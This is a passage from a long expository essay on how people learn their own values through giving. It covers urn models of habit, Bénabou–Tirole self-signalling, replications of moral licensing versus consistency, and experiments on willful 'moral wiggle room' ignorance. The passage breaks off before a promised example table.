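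Suppose 70% of Ana's gifts will leave her feeling good if giving suits her, and 30% will if it doesn't. She starts with even odds and keeps giving as long as she thinks there is at least a one-in-four chance that it suits her. If bad experiences ever outnumber good ones by two, her estimate drops to 16% and she stops. Even if giving does suit her, the probability that this will happen is (0.3/0.7)², or 18%, and she will then never learn that it suits her.

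The opposite mistake corrects itself. If giving doesn't suit Ana but her first few gifts happen to go well, she will keep giving and eventually learn from bad experiences that it doesn't suit her. This kind of learning can therefore leave some people too pessimistic about giving, but it won't leave anyone permanently too optimistic. A perfect memory wouldn't help Ana, because the evidence she needs doesn't exist. More patience would, since she would give more gifts before deciding, but Battigalli and colleagues note that even patient people can get stuck with a mistaken belief, because another experiment becomes less valuable to them as they grow surer of what they believe.

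### When giving changes the giver

Now suppose that Ana has no fixed type and that each decision makes her a little more inclined to decide the same way again. A simple model is an urn with one white ball for giving and one black ball for refusing. At each appeal, she draws a ball, does what it indicates, and puts it back along with another ball of the same colour.

Her first decision is a toss-up. If she gives, the chance that she gives next time is two thirds, and if she gives again it is three quarters. The probability of any particular sequence of $n$ decisions that includes $k$ gifts is

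$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}$$

Those gifts could come in $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ different orders, so the probability of exactly $k$ gifts is $1/(n+1)$, whatever $k$ is. After nine appeals, Ana is equally likely to have given zero, four or nine times.

As the urn fills, each new ball matters less, and her rate of giving settles. It is equally likely to settle at any rate between 0 and 100%. If a thousand people start with identical urns, about half of them will end up giving less than a quarter of the time or more than three quarters of the time. The first draw has a lasting effect, since someone who begins with a gift has a 75% chance of ending up giving more than half the time.

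None of these people is mistaken about herself, because there was no earlier fact about how generous she was. Their behavior also doesn't become completely fixed, since even a person who gives 95% of the time sometimes refuses.

In the urn, a decision made twenty years ago counts as much as yesterday's. Moran, Fosset and colleagues (2020), in *By Force of Habit*, study what happens when the influence of past choices fades. The attraction of option $x$ at time $t$ is

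$$U(x,t)=U_0(x)\Big(1+\sum_{t'\,:\,x\text{ chosen}}\phi(t-t')\Big)$$

Here $U_0(x)$ is the option's value without any habit, and $\phi$ is the boost from having chosen it before, which is smaller for choices further in the past. Suppose Ana supports one of many equally good charities. Each month she considers another at random, and she is more likely to switch if it attracts her more. The longer she stays with one charity, the stronger her habit becomes.

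If the boosts from past choices add up to a finite total, she will always switch eventually, though it can take a very long time. The average wait grows exponentially with the strength of the habit and with how consistently she picks the more attractive option. With one set of parameters, she stays for about 12 years, and doubling the strength of the habit raises that to about 1,800. If the influence of a choice fades more slowly than in inverse proportion to its age, the total boost has no upper limit, and there is some chance that she never switches. She could get stuck in the same way with a worse charity, though Moran and colleagues analyse only equally good options.

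### Evidence that choosing changes preferences

Psychologists have tried to observe such changes as they happen. In Jack Brehm's classic 1956 *free-choice* experiment, participants rated a set of items, chose between two they had rated about equally, then rated everything again. They now rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Hornsby and Love (2020) review the many later versions in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*.

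In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected that part of the effect would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Ana rates two posters 5 out of 10 each, but her ratings are slightly off, and she really likes one at 6 and the other at 4. She will probably choose the one she likes better. If she then rates them more accurately, at 6 and 4, the choice will seem to have pushed the ratings apart, even though her preferences were the same all along. Chen and Risen showed that ratings also moved apart between the first set and the second when participants chose only after giving both, so the choice could not have caused the change.

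Later experiments avoided the problem by ensuring that the choice could not reflect what people already liked. Hornsby and Love describe one in which participants chose blindly between two masked holiday destinations and saw which was which only after pressing a key. The experimenters had assigned the outcomes at random, but participants still came to rate their "chosen" destination more favourably. The artefact can't explain this result, so choosing seems to have some effect of its own.

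Outside the laboratory, a study of 283,000 British shoppers found that the more often people had repeated a choice, the more likely they were to repeat it again. This result is harder to interpret, because someone who has bought the same coffee twenty times in a row has probably always liked it. Unless the analysis compares shoppers with their own earlier behaviour, fixed tastes could produce the same pattern.

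In Hornsby and Love's experiments, the effect spread to things that people had not chosen. Participants designed a toy robot and then preferred an unfamiliar pattern if they found it was on the robot's back. Others chose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. When they learned one of their chosen candidate's political beliefs, they were more likely to agree with it, whether it was traditionally left-wing or right-wing. If Ana supports an animal charity because its collector was friendly, she might start to care more about animals, and so favour other animal charities too.

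These experiments still don't show which route was at work. A person who correctly allowed for the circumstances would learn nothing about her politics from preferring a cat lover. But people often forget to allow for circumstances, and a participant might have thought, "I picked her, so I must agree with her." This mistaken inference about her existing values would look just like a change in them, and if she then acted on it, her values might actually change.

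#### Altruistic capital

Aristotle thought that people become virtuous by practising virtue. The economists Nava Ashraf and Oriana Bandiera describe something similar, *altruistic capital*, a stock that grows with each good deed and makes further ones more likely. Hofmeier and Strang (2023) tested this idea in two experiments in *Image Concerns and the Dynamics of Prosocial Behavior*. They reasoned that people who gave more at first because someone was watching should also give more later, when nobody was.

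In the first experiment, 203 people could earn up to €2.90 for a charity by counting zeros in tables, either in private or while another participant monitored them. They then decided in private how much of their own €5 to give. The observed group raised €2.18 per person and later gave €1.30, while the private group raised €2.00 and gave €1.03. The difference in giving could easily be chance. In the second experiment, 77 people raised money by pressing keys, and there was again no significant carry-over.

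These results are weak evidence against altruistic capital, because having an observer raised first-stage donations by only 18 cents in the first experiment and 2 cents in the second. Even if the full 18 cents had carried over to the second stage, the first experiment could not have reliably detected it, since its estimate of second-stage giving had a margin of error of about 44 cents. A habit of generosity might also take longer to form than a single laboratory session.

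### Lapses as precedents

People who have resolved to do something often treat one failure as decisive. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) explain why this can be reasonable, and even useful. The agent in their model doesn't know the strength of its will, meaning how well it resists temptation under stress. It learns this while it is tempted but can't accurately recall the feeling later, so it has to judge its strength from whether it gave in.

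Suppose Ana has two free Saturdays. On each, she can stay home, go to a food bank until lunchtime, or go there for the whole day. The figures below show how much she values each option when she considers it calmly.

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Staying at home | 40 |
| Leaving at lunchtime | 45 |
| Staying all day, after subtracting 8 for the effort | 55 |

On Saturday morning, Ana is tempted to stay home, which feels worth 50. She will go to the food bank only if she expects at least that much from it, so she must think there is at least a 50% chance that she is strong-willed and will stay all day. By the afternoon, she is tired. The effort of staying feels like 10 if her will is strong and 20 if it is weak, while the benefit is worth 18. If only that day mattered, a weak-willed Ana would leave.

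But leaving would also show her that her will is weak, and next Saturday she wouldn't bother to go. She would then lose 5, the difference between a morning's volunteering and a day at home. Staying leaves her only 2 worse off, so she stays. Her fear of setting a precedent makes up for her lack of self-control. This works only if she is likely enough to remember a lapse. If the chance of remembering is below 40%, the expected loss from leaving is less than 2 and she leaves. In an earlier, less technical account, *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2001) recommend rules that make lapses easy to notice, such as one cigarette after each meal instead of three a day.

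Forcing Ana to behave well can backfire. Suppose she starts out only 40% confident that she is strong-willed. If she is free to choose, she goes on the first Saturday. A weak-willed Ana would stay all day two thirds of the time, so staying all day raises her confidence only to 50%. That is just enough for her to consider going again, and in the model's solution she has a 32% chance overall of going on the second Saturday. If her mother had forced her to stay all day on the first Saturday, she would have learned nothing about herself, so her confidence would still be 40% and she would stay at home on the second.

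A 2001 experiment by Kirby and Guastello fits the idea that people treat their choices as precedents. Participants preferred a smaller sum immediately to a larger one six days later, but reversed this preference when both payments were further off. The experimenters then told them that they would face the same choice five times over 40 days and could decide differently each time. A third switched to the larger, later sum. When the experimenters suggested to another group that their first choice was the best indication of their later ones, 46% switched, although the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

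The same fear can make people too strict. If Ana can't tell a real excuse from an invented one, she may go to the food bank with a fever because she wouldn't trust herself if she stayed in bed. Bénabou and Tirole show that such compulsive behaviour is more likely when self-confidence is low and excuses are hard to check. They suggest that misers and workaholics may be afraid of seeming weak to themselves.

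#### Escalating commitment

Past investments can also make it harder to stop investing. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students allocated research money to one of two divisions of a company. Students who had made the first allocation themselves later gave that division more money if it had done badly than if it had done well.

Self-signalling is one explanation of such *escalating commitment*. The more of her life Ana has built around a charity, the more she wants to believe that she cares about it. Suppose that she has a 60% chance of caring, and that stopping would convince her that she doesn't. If being sure that she cares is worth $10 more to her than being sure that she doesn't, she will pay up to $6 to avoid the bad news. If it is worth $20 more, she will pay up to $12. Her values and her beliefs about them are the same in both cases. But each year of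 involvement raises the amount she will pay to avoid the bad news, and paying it involves her further with the charity.

#### Distrusting one's future selves

Ana can also get stuck without any doubt about her values, if she doesn't trust herself to carry on. Suppose that each month she can make a routine gift that is worth 1 to her on balance, or find a better cause and make a gift worth 3. Giving nothing is worth 0. She has made the routine gift every month for years, and she is convinced that if she ever broke the streak, she would give up altogether. If she gives each month 90% of the weight of the month before, keeping the streak is worth

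$$1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots=10$$

Breaking her routine to make the better gift would be worth 3, followed by nothing. So she makes the routine gift and correctly expects to do the same next month, when she will reason the same way. Yet all her future selves would prefer to make the better gift every month, which would be worth 30.

The pattern depends on her fear that breaking the streak would lead her to give up. But if she did break it, she would have no reason to give up the following month, since the better gift would still be available. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a lapse is real evidence of a weak will, so it makes sense for Ana to lose confidence after one. Here, a lapse wouldn't be evidence of anything. Because she never breaks the streak, she never discovers that her fear is unfounded, much like the gambler who never bets on black. Someone who saw only her donations might also conclude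 that she didn't much care where her money went, when she actually lacked trust in herself.

### Telling the two routes apart

No one can tell from Ana's choices alone, however long the record, whether her beliefs are stuck or her values have changed. The urn with one ball of each colour produces exactly the same pattern of choices as a group of people who each have a fixed rate of giving, with the rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. In both cases, someone who has given nine times out of ten will probably give again.

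She might also repeat herself for a reason that has nothing to do with her values. In *Deeper Habits* (Khaw and Zorrilla, 2018), participants decided whether to buy or decline individual assets. Switching cost nothing and they had all the relevant information throughout, but their past choices still influenced them. Khaw and Zorrilla show that models of habit formation don't fit the data, and argue that people were saving themselves the effort of thinking again.

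An experimenter would have to intervene, and the two routes predict different results:

| Intervention | If Ana's beliefs are stuck | If giving changes her values |
|---|---|---|
| A coin decides whether she gives at the first few appeals, and she knows it | Her later giving doesn't depend on the coin | She gives more later if the coin made her give |
| After years of giving, she gets back a full record of what she felt at each appeal | She changes course if the record contradicts her self-image | She carries on much as before |
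| She receives no appeals for several years | She resumes where she left off | She gives less, if the habit has faded |

The first test isn't conclusive by itself. A gift that a coin forced on Ana is no evidence of her type, but she may find that she enjoys giving, which would change her beliefs about her values without changing the values. She might also fail to allow for the coin and treat the forced gifts as evidence of her values. The second test is more decisive because it supplies the evidence she had lost. It would show her that she felt nothing at nearly all of the early appeals and started giving because of two misleading moods. If she then changes course, that suggests a mistaken self-image had kept her giving. If she believes the record and still wants to give, she has probably come to care.

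## When one good deed leads to another and when it excuses a bad one

Suppose Ana gave to the charity in spring and receives another appeal in summer. She may give again because she now thinks of herself as a giver, which psychologists call *consistency*. In one form, the *foot-in-the-door* effect, people who agree to a small favour become more likely to agree to a larger one. But Ana may feel that she has done her share and refuse the charity or pad her expenses with less guilt, which is called *moral licensing*. In *moral cleansing*, people do good to make up for a wrong.

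### The founding experiments

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser had a researcher ask Californian householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed. Another researcher had asked some householders two weeks before to display a three-inch sign about safe driving, and 76% of them agreed to the large sign. Even an earlier request to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful raised the figure to 47%. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who had said yes once began to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

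Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published the best-known licensing experiments in 2001. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, in which one group judged statements such as "Most women are better off at home taking care of the children", while another judged milder versions about "some women". The first group had more to disagree with, and so more chance to feel they had shown they weren't sexist. Everyone then read about a cement company that needed a tough negotiator and said whether the job suited a man or a woman better. Men who had judged the "most women" statements leaned further toward hiring a man than men who had judged the milder ones, by 0.87 standard deviations. Among women the difference was only 0.10. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

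Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues tested licensing and cleansing together in 2009. They asked 46 students to write a story about themselves using positive words such as "generous" and "kind", negative words such as "greedy" and "selfish", or neutral words, and then invited them to donate up to $10 to charity. On average, students gave $1.07 after using the positive words, $2.71 after the neutral words, and $5.30 after the negative words.

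### How well the findings have held up

Blanken and colleagues (2014), in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, repeated Sachdeva's experiments, the source of the last of these results, with samples of 105, 150 and 940 people and could not confirm the original findings. In 2009, another team had used the same kind of writing task and found that flattering words made people behave better.

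Monin and Miller's experiments have replicated little better. When many laboratories jointly repeated the first with more than 3,000 people, they found an effect of about 0.14, similar for men and women. Xiao and colleagues repeated the second, in which participants first choose among five job applicants. For some participants, the outstanding applicant is a woman or a Black man, so choosing on merit also seems to prove that they aren't prejudiced. Among 932 Americans, this had almost no effect on whether people later preferred a white candidate for another job (0.02 to 0.08). It made them less likely to prefer a man (0.38 to 0.50), the opposite of what licensing predicts.

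Earlier surveys of the whole literature looked more favourable to moral licensing. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, Blanken and colleagues (2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of 0.31. If that were right, the average person would behave worse after a good deed than about 62% of people who had not done one. But published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this using two methods. One reduced the estimate to 0.18 and the other to −0.05, a negligible effect in the direction of consistency.

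Corrections of this kind depend on assumptions about which results are missing. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing: An Empirical Audit and Review*, avoided the problem by drawing studies at random from the literature and running them again online, with samples two and a half times as large. They compared 25 findings:

| | Original studies | Repeated studies |
|---|---|---|
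| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

Three of the five cases of consistency involved charitable giving. Most of the original studies were too small to reliably detect even the effects they reported.

Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, combined licensing and foot-in-the-door studies in one analysis of 217 effects and 31,242 people. The overall average effect was close to zero (0.04), but results varied with the type of study and behaviour. Good deeds increased later bad behaviour, such as cheating (0.25), but did not reduce later good behaviour, such as donating. In foot-in-the-door studies with a charitable or helpful request, a first good deed increased later ones (0.44). However, those studies had only about 90 participants on average, and none of the 58 unpublished results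 that Ferguson and colleagues collected came from that line of research, so the figure could be inflated by missing studies that found no effect.

A meta-analysis of moral cleansing combined 132 effects from 14,443 people. People who had done, recalled or imagined something bad then did more good than a control group, with an effect size of 0.27. The analysis found no reliable evidence that one bad deed led to another.

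On this evidence, Ana's spring gift probably won't make her turn down the summer appeal. It might make her slightly more willing to cheat on something else, but Ferguson and colleagues found signs that missing studies had inflated that result too.

### Whether anyone is watching

If Ana's first gift affects her through her self-image, it should do so even when nobody else knows about it. Rotella and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, sorted licensing studies by whether other people could see what participants did. Before correcting for missing studies, they found an effect of 0.13 among people who were alone, 0.27 among people with others nearby, and 0.65 among people who knew someone was watching. After the correction, the first two effects fell to about zero, while the third fell only to 0.51.

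Rotella and colleagues conclude that licensing is mainly about reputation. A person who has impressed an observer can then behave a little worse in front of them without much harm to their reputation. This might also explain the failed replications, since researchers have moved their experiments online, where participants rarely feel watched. All of Donnelly and colleagues' studies were online.

The result for people who knew someone was watching is based on only 11 effects from 546 people, and the corrected estimate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0 to 0.79. The 115 studies weren't randomly assigned to have observers, so those with observers may have differed in other ways. A reputation helps only with people who know about it, so licensing should weaken when different people witness the two deeds. But Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies that kept the two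 audiences separate and studies that didn't, although only 28 of their effects came from studies with separate audiences.

If Rotella and colleagues are right, most evidence of licensing has little to do with how people learn their own values. Consistency is harder to explain by reputation, because it appeared in anonymous online studies and, in Freedman and Fraser's experiment, when a different researcher made the second request.

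### Why a first deed might work both ways

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, giving rises and then falls as people become more confident in their own altruism, so a good deed can produce either consistency or licensing. In the worked case with the $5 gift, a good deed that raises this confidence from 0.1 to 0.3 increases giving from 25% to 75%, while one that raises it from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts giving from 100% to zero.

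An experiment that mixed the two kinds of people could easily miss both effects. Suppose two thirds of the participants start with a confidence of 0.1 and one third with 0.7. Without a first deed, half of the participants give. After a deed that raises everyone's confidence by 0.2, half still give, but not the same people. Some published null results could have arisen this way, or because the first deed had no effect. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations only by measuring confidence beforehand.

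With the same numbers, the model also produces cleansing, because a bad deed that lowers someone's confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 raises giving from zero to 100%. People who start at 0.9 already give nothing, so another good deed changes nothing. If most participants think highly of themselves, the model therefore predicts cleansing without any licensing of refusals to give, which is roughly what Ferguson and colleagues found. But it also predicts that a bad deed will make unsure people behave worse, and Ferguson's team found no reliable sign of that. The model also can't explain why confident people would respond to the foot-in-the-door technique.

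Another difficulty in explaining the boost is that experimenters choose first requests that nearly everyone accepts. If selfish people would also have said yes, a careful reasoner would learn almost nothing about herself from accepting. The explanation works only if participants take their deed at face value, as Prelec and Bodner suspect most people do.

#### What the first deed cost

In *Paying to Be Nice* (2012), Ayelet Gneezy and colleagues proposed that the effect of a good deed on later behavior depends on its cost. People learn something about their values from a costly deed and go on to act accordingly, but they learn little from a deed that costs nothing and may then feel free to behave worse.

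Ferguson and colleagues tested this roughly by comparing real first deeds with hypothetical ones, which require no effort or sacrifice. Real deeds led to consistency (an effect size of 0.16) and hypothetical ones to licensing (0.17). But the real deeds came disproportionately from foot-in-the-door research. After the researchers adjusted for that and for the kind of behaviour measured afterwards, the remaining difference could have been due to chance. In licensing studies, Rotella and colleagues found about as much licensing after real good deeds (0.26) as after imagined ones (0.24), before correcting for publication bias. Real deeds can also take almost no effort, as with displaying a three-inch sign, which produced one of the most famous cases of consistency.

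The two explanations make different predictions about how a first deed will affect Ana's later giving:

| Ana's self-image and first deed | Hill-shaped result | Cost of the first deed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of her altruism, cheap deed | Little change | No increase, perhaps a fall |
| Unsure of her altruism, costly deed | Gives more | Gives more |
| Confident of her altruism, cheap deed | Usually little change | No increase, perhaps a fall |
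| Confident of her altruism, costly deed | Gives less | Gives more |

The most useful test case is a person who is already confident in her generosity and has made a large sacrifice to do a good deed. If her confidence rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the hill-shaped result predicts that she will stop giving, whereas Gneezy and colleagues' proposal predicts that she will continue. An experimenter would need to measure people's confidence in their own generosity well in advance, then randomly offer each person a first deed that requires either a small or a large sacrifice. The comparison would have to include everyone who received the offer, because if it left out those who declined, the people remaining in the large-sacrifice group would be more altruistic from the start and would give more later, whatever they had learned from the first deed.

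#### Credits and credentials

Psychologists have mostly explained licensing in two other ways. In the *moral credits* account, good deeds earn people credit that can offset later bad ones. In the *moral credentials* account, a good record changes how a later act looks. For example, a manager who has hired women can prefer a man for the next job and see the choice as based on merit.

If past good deeds act as credentials, they should excuse a later act most when it is in the same area of life and when it is open to interpretation. Ferguson and colleagues treated failing to do good as more ambiguous than doing harm, and found consistency where this account predicts licensing. When they classified ambiguity differently, they found no effect. Xiao and colleagues studied whether a record of fair hiring excused a later preference for men, and found no evidence that fairness by race was a weaker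 credential than fairness by sex.

A 2026 experiment, *Moral Regulation in Sequential Decisions*, gives some support to the credits explanation. Participants chose between a fair and an unfair division of money, and the experimenters varied how far each participant was responsible for what the other person received. Among those who chose fairly, participants who were responsible for the good outcome later donated less to charity. A fair choice should reveal much the same about a person's values whether or not it decides the outcome, so the lower donations are easier to explain by a feeling of having already done some good than by what participants had learned about themselves. Among those who chose unfairly, responsibility had no effect on donations on average.

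In *Moral Accounting and Real Effort*, Feess, Sarel and Schilling (2026) point out that results also vary because some studies let participants choose the first deed and others assign it. An assigned deed is no evidence of the participants' values, but it could still leave them feeling that they had done their part.

### Generous in public, selfish in private

Hong and colleagues derive licensing from a concern with image, without assuming any moral bank account. In their single-appeal model, people give if their satisfaction from giving is above a cutoff. Now suppose that a second, unexpected appeal arrives, and the same audience sees both decisions. The audience can be Ana herself. If the first cutoff was $v_1$, the second cutoff $v_2$ solves

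$$v_2-c+\mu\big[E(v\mid v\ge v_2)-E(v\mid v_1\le v<v_2)\big]=0$$

As before, $v$ is the satisfaction from giving, $c$ the cost and $\mu$ the weight on image. The last term is what the audience thinks of someone who gave the first time and refused the second. The audience knows her generosity is at least $v_1$, so it thinks better of her than of someone who refused the only appeal she received.

Suppose each gift costs $8, $\mu$ is 1, and satisfaction from giving is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. At a single appeal, giving improves a person's image by $5, so the cutoff is $3 and 70% of people give. At a second appeal, people who gave before gain only $3.50 in image by giving again, so the cutoff rises to $4.50 and 55% of people give. Another 15% gave the first time but now refuse, because their earlier gift protects them from looking thoroughly selfish.

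The model explains cleansing less well. In the model, people who refused the first appeal may give at the second if the second gift costs little enough. But their earlier refusal limits how good they can now look, so they have less to gain from giving than people who received no earlier appeal. The model therefore doesn't explain why people in experiments do more good after a wrong than a control group does. Guilt may be a better explanation.

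#### Two audiences

Hong and colleagues are mainly interested in people whose good deeds have different audiences. Suppose everyone sees whether Ana gives to public appeals, but only her friends see whether she helps in private. The equation above then gives her private cutoff, with the public cutoff, $v_{pub}$, in place of $v_1$ and the private cutoff, $v_{priv}$, in place of $v_2$. If a share $t$ of her decisions is public, the public cutoff solves

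$$v_{pub}-c+\mu\Big[E(v\mid v\ge v_{pub})-E(v\mid v<v_{pub})+\frac{1-t}{t}\big(E(v\mid v_{pub}\le v<v_{priv})-E(v\mid v<v_{pub})\big)\Big]=0$$

The extra term appears because her friends see the public gifts as well. When few decisions are public, a little public generosity improves her image with everyone, so it is a cheap way to look good. With the same numbers as before, the share of people who give is:

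| Share of decisions that are public | Give in public | Give in private | Give overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 100% | 70% | 76% |
| 50% | 88% | 64% | 76% |
| 80% | 75% | 58% | 72% |
| All | 70% | | 70% |

When 20% of decisions are public, everyone gives in public, so a public gift is no evidence of generosity and doesn't excuse selfishness in private. As more decisions become public, looking good requires more giving, and some people stop. Public gifts from those who continue are then better evidence of generosity, which makes it safer for them to be selfish in private. Making more behaviour visible can therefore reduce both public and private giving. If friends also disliked hypocrisy for its own sake, the gap between public and private giving would shrink.

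#### The laboratory test

To test these predictions, Hong and colleagues recruited 179 students at Wuhan University in 2022. Each could buy lunches for up to five low-paid sanitation workers for 20 yuan per lunch, and a charity passed on 30 yuan to each worker. Five other students were observers. The donors made decisions for six situations, in which the number of public lunches ranged from zero to five. All the observers would see a public decision, but only some would see a private one. One situation, chosen at random, then took effect, and each observer rated the donor's generosity from 0 to 5. Each point earned some donors 5 yuan and others 3 yuan.

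When every decision was private, 59% of donors gave, and when every decision was public, 57% did. In each of the four situations that mixed the two, donors gave more often than this in public and less often in private. Public and private giving both fell as the share of public decisions grew. Each donor made ten yes-or-no decisions. Only ten of the 1,024 possible combinations of answers fit the theory, and three quarters of the donors chose one of them, though 51 of these 134 people either always gave or never gave.

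The results for total giving were less consistent. When points were worth 3 yuan, total giving rose and then fell as the public share grew, as in the example above, but this pattern could have been due to chance. When points were worth 5 yuan, total giving fell and then rose. Hong and colleagues predict a rise followed by a fall only for some distributions of generosity, and they may have missed an initial rise because they changed the public share in steps of one fifth.

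Donors, observers and recipients were anonymous to one another, so donors had little reason to care about their ratings except for the money. Hong and colleagues tied payment to ratings so that the value of a good image would be exactly proportional to them. Looking selfish to six people may not be twice as embarrassing as looking selfish to three, and such differences could be mistaken for licensing. The experiment therefore shows that people can work out when a public good deed will cover for private selfishness, and that many will act on this when it earns them money. It doesn't test whether people want to think well of themselves, or whether they would excuse themselves from a second gift that nobody else would know about.

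## Experiments on whether people signal to themselves

To test whether people care what their actions show them about themselves, an experimenter needs a choice that other motives can't explain. Even a private gift has several possible explanations. If Ana slips $10 into an unmarked envelope, she may want to help someone or simply enjoy giving, which economists call *warm glow*. She may also be following a habit, have misunderstood the task, or suspect that somebody will find out. Quattrone and Tversky's cold-water experiment ruled out most of these explanations, but experiments on moral choices can seldom do the same.

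The motives are easier to tell apart if Ana can also find out, for free, whether her gift would do any good:

| Motive | Does she give when nobody will know? | Does she check whether the gift would help? |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Yes, if it helps enough | Yes |
| Warm glow | Yes | It doesn't matter to her |
| Habit | Yes, if she usually gives | Only if she usually checks |
| Confusion | Haphazardly | Haphazardly, even if her own money isn't at stake |
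| Reputation | No | It doesn't matter to her |
| Self-signalling | Yes, if refusing would look bad to her | She may avoid checking, so that she can keep the money without looking bad to herself |

Self-signalling is the only motive in the table that gives her a reason to avoid free and relevant information.

### Choosing not to know

In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published an experiment in which people could avoid information this way. One player, called the dictator, chose between two options that determined both his own payment and that of an anonymous recipient. Option A always paid the dictator a dollar more, but its effect on the recipient depended on which of two situations applied:

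| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for the dictator, $1 for the recipient | $6 for the dictator, $5 for the recipient |
| Option B | $5 each | $5 for the dictator, $1 for the recipient |

When dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, 74% chose option B. Another 32 dictators knew only that the two situations were equally likely, and could click a button to find out which one applied. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann 2013) reports that 44% of them didn't click, and that 86% of those who didn't click chose option A. Among those of the 32 whose interests did conflict with the recipient's, 37% chose option B, half the rate among dictators who knew from the start.

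Someone who would give up $1 so that a stranger gets $4 more should click the button to learn the consequences. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people who choose fairly when they know the consequences don't care much about the fair outcome. They concluded that these people dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or others, and will use any *moral wiggle room* that lets them act selfishly without appearing so.

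The experiment was small, with only 19 dictators in the group that knew of the conflict. Its results could also have other explanations, because clicking took a little extra effort and the experimenters could connect each choice to the person they paid.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment with 54 students and removed both problems. Each dictator opened one of two folders, labelled "reveal" and "do not reveal", so finding out took no more effort than staying ignorant. The dictators then took their own pay from an envelope and dropped the recipient's share into a box, so the experimenters could not learn who had chosen what. Even so, 53% chose not to know. When interests conflicted, 22% chose the fair option, compared with 78% of those who had the information from the start. One recipient, asked to guess why a dictator might open the "do not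 reveal" folder, suggested that the dictator might want "to remain blind to what they are doing to the other person".

The groups were even smaller than in the original, but larger studies have found the same pattern. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in 22 studies, found that 40% avoided the information and that the option to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 45% avoided it across 14 studies that used Dana and colleagues' game, though individual studies range from 16% to 73%.

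Bénabou and Henkel describe a study in which Lauren Feiler had the same people make decisions both with and without the option of staying ignorant of the consequences. A significant share of those who chose generously when they had to know the consequences preferred not to know when they had the option. This is hard to explain by stable altruism, but people could still have skipped the information because they weren't paying attention.

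### How much of the avoidance is about image

Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, measured how much people avoid information when they have no image to protect. Their control condition used the same game, except that the money that would have gone to the dictator went to a third person. Participants in this condition could look up the consequences and do what they thought right without losing anything, so if they still chose to stay ignorant, it must have been for reasons other than image.

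The results of their six studies were:

| Study | Avoided information when their own money was at stake | Avoided it when only other people's money was | Share of avoidance due to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 54% | 19% |
| 2 | 72% | 55% | 24% |
| 3 | 65% | 51% | 22% |
| 4 | 62% | 41% | 34% |
| 5 | 65% | 56% | 14% |
| 6 | 73% | 52% | 29% |

In the first study, image can account for 13 of the 67 percentage points, or 19%. Earlier researchers had often compared avoidance with the share of people who choose selfishly when they know the consequences. That share was 33% in the first study, so their comparison would have attributed 34 of the 67 points, or about half, to image.

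Much of the remaining avoidance seems to come from inattention, laziness or confusion. In the third study, Exley and Kessler used payoffs that removed any conflict between the two recipients, and participants couldn't choose an option until they had decided whether to see the information. Avoidance fell from 45% to 20% among people whose own money wasn't at stake. Indifference to the recipients probably doesn't explain the avoidance, because when one option paid both players more, 97% of informed participants chose it.

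When both payments went to the decision maker, 55% of participants still didn't look up which option paid them more in total. Bénabou and Henkel cite three other experiments in which people avoided information about their own payoffs much less often than information about a recipient's, so how often people stay ignorant by accident probably depends on the experiment's design.

Exley and Kessler's percentages cover self-image and social image together. Participants were anonymous to one another, but some may still have cared what the experimenters thought. But subtracting one condition from the other could understate how many people have an image motive. Someone who wants to protect her self-image but is also too lazy to click will stay ignorant in both conditions, so the subtraction counts her choice as laziness alone.

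People may instead follow a rule that demands less of them when they don't know the consequences. Spiekermann reports that he and Arne Weiss proposed that some people think they must be fair when they know a choice will harm someone, but may do as they like when they are unsure. Such a person might stay ignorant to avoid an obligation, without worrying about what her choice reveals about her. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, point out that Dana and colleagues wrote interchangeably of excuses, feeling less compelled to give, and weaker norms, although these could have different causes.

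People can also adopt a convenient rule and come to believe it. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow in which pairs of people stuffed the same number of envelopes but were credited at different rates, which everyone knew were arbitrary. The "dictator" in each pair, who divided the joint earnings, always had the higher rate, and dictators kept an average of 59%. They then divided money between two strangers in the same positions, with nothing to gain, and still favoured the one with the higher rate. People who had not first divided money with a partner split the strangers' earnings equally.

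### Why ignorance is not a confession

Grossman and van der Weele (2017), in *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions*, use a model of self-signalling to show why avoiding information can damage a person's self-image less than an informed refusal to give. If Ana throws away a charity's letter without checking whether its work does any good, the evidence about her preferences is less clear, so she can go on believing that she would have given if she had known the work did good. If she later concluded that only a selfish person would throw the letter away unchecked, her ignorance would damage her self-image as much as an informed refusal.

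A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose there are three types of people, and each would value being sure of her type by the amount in the last column:

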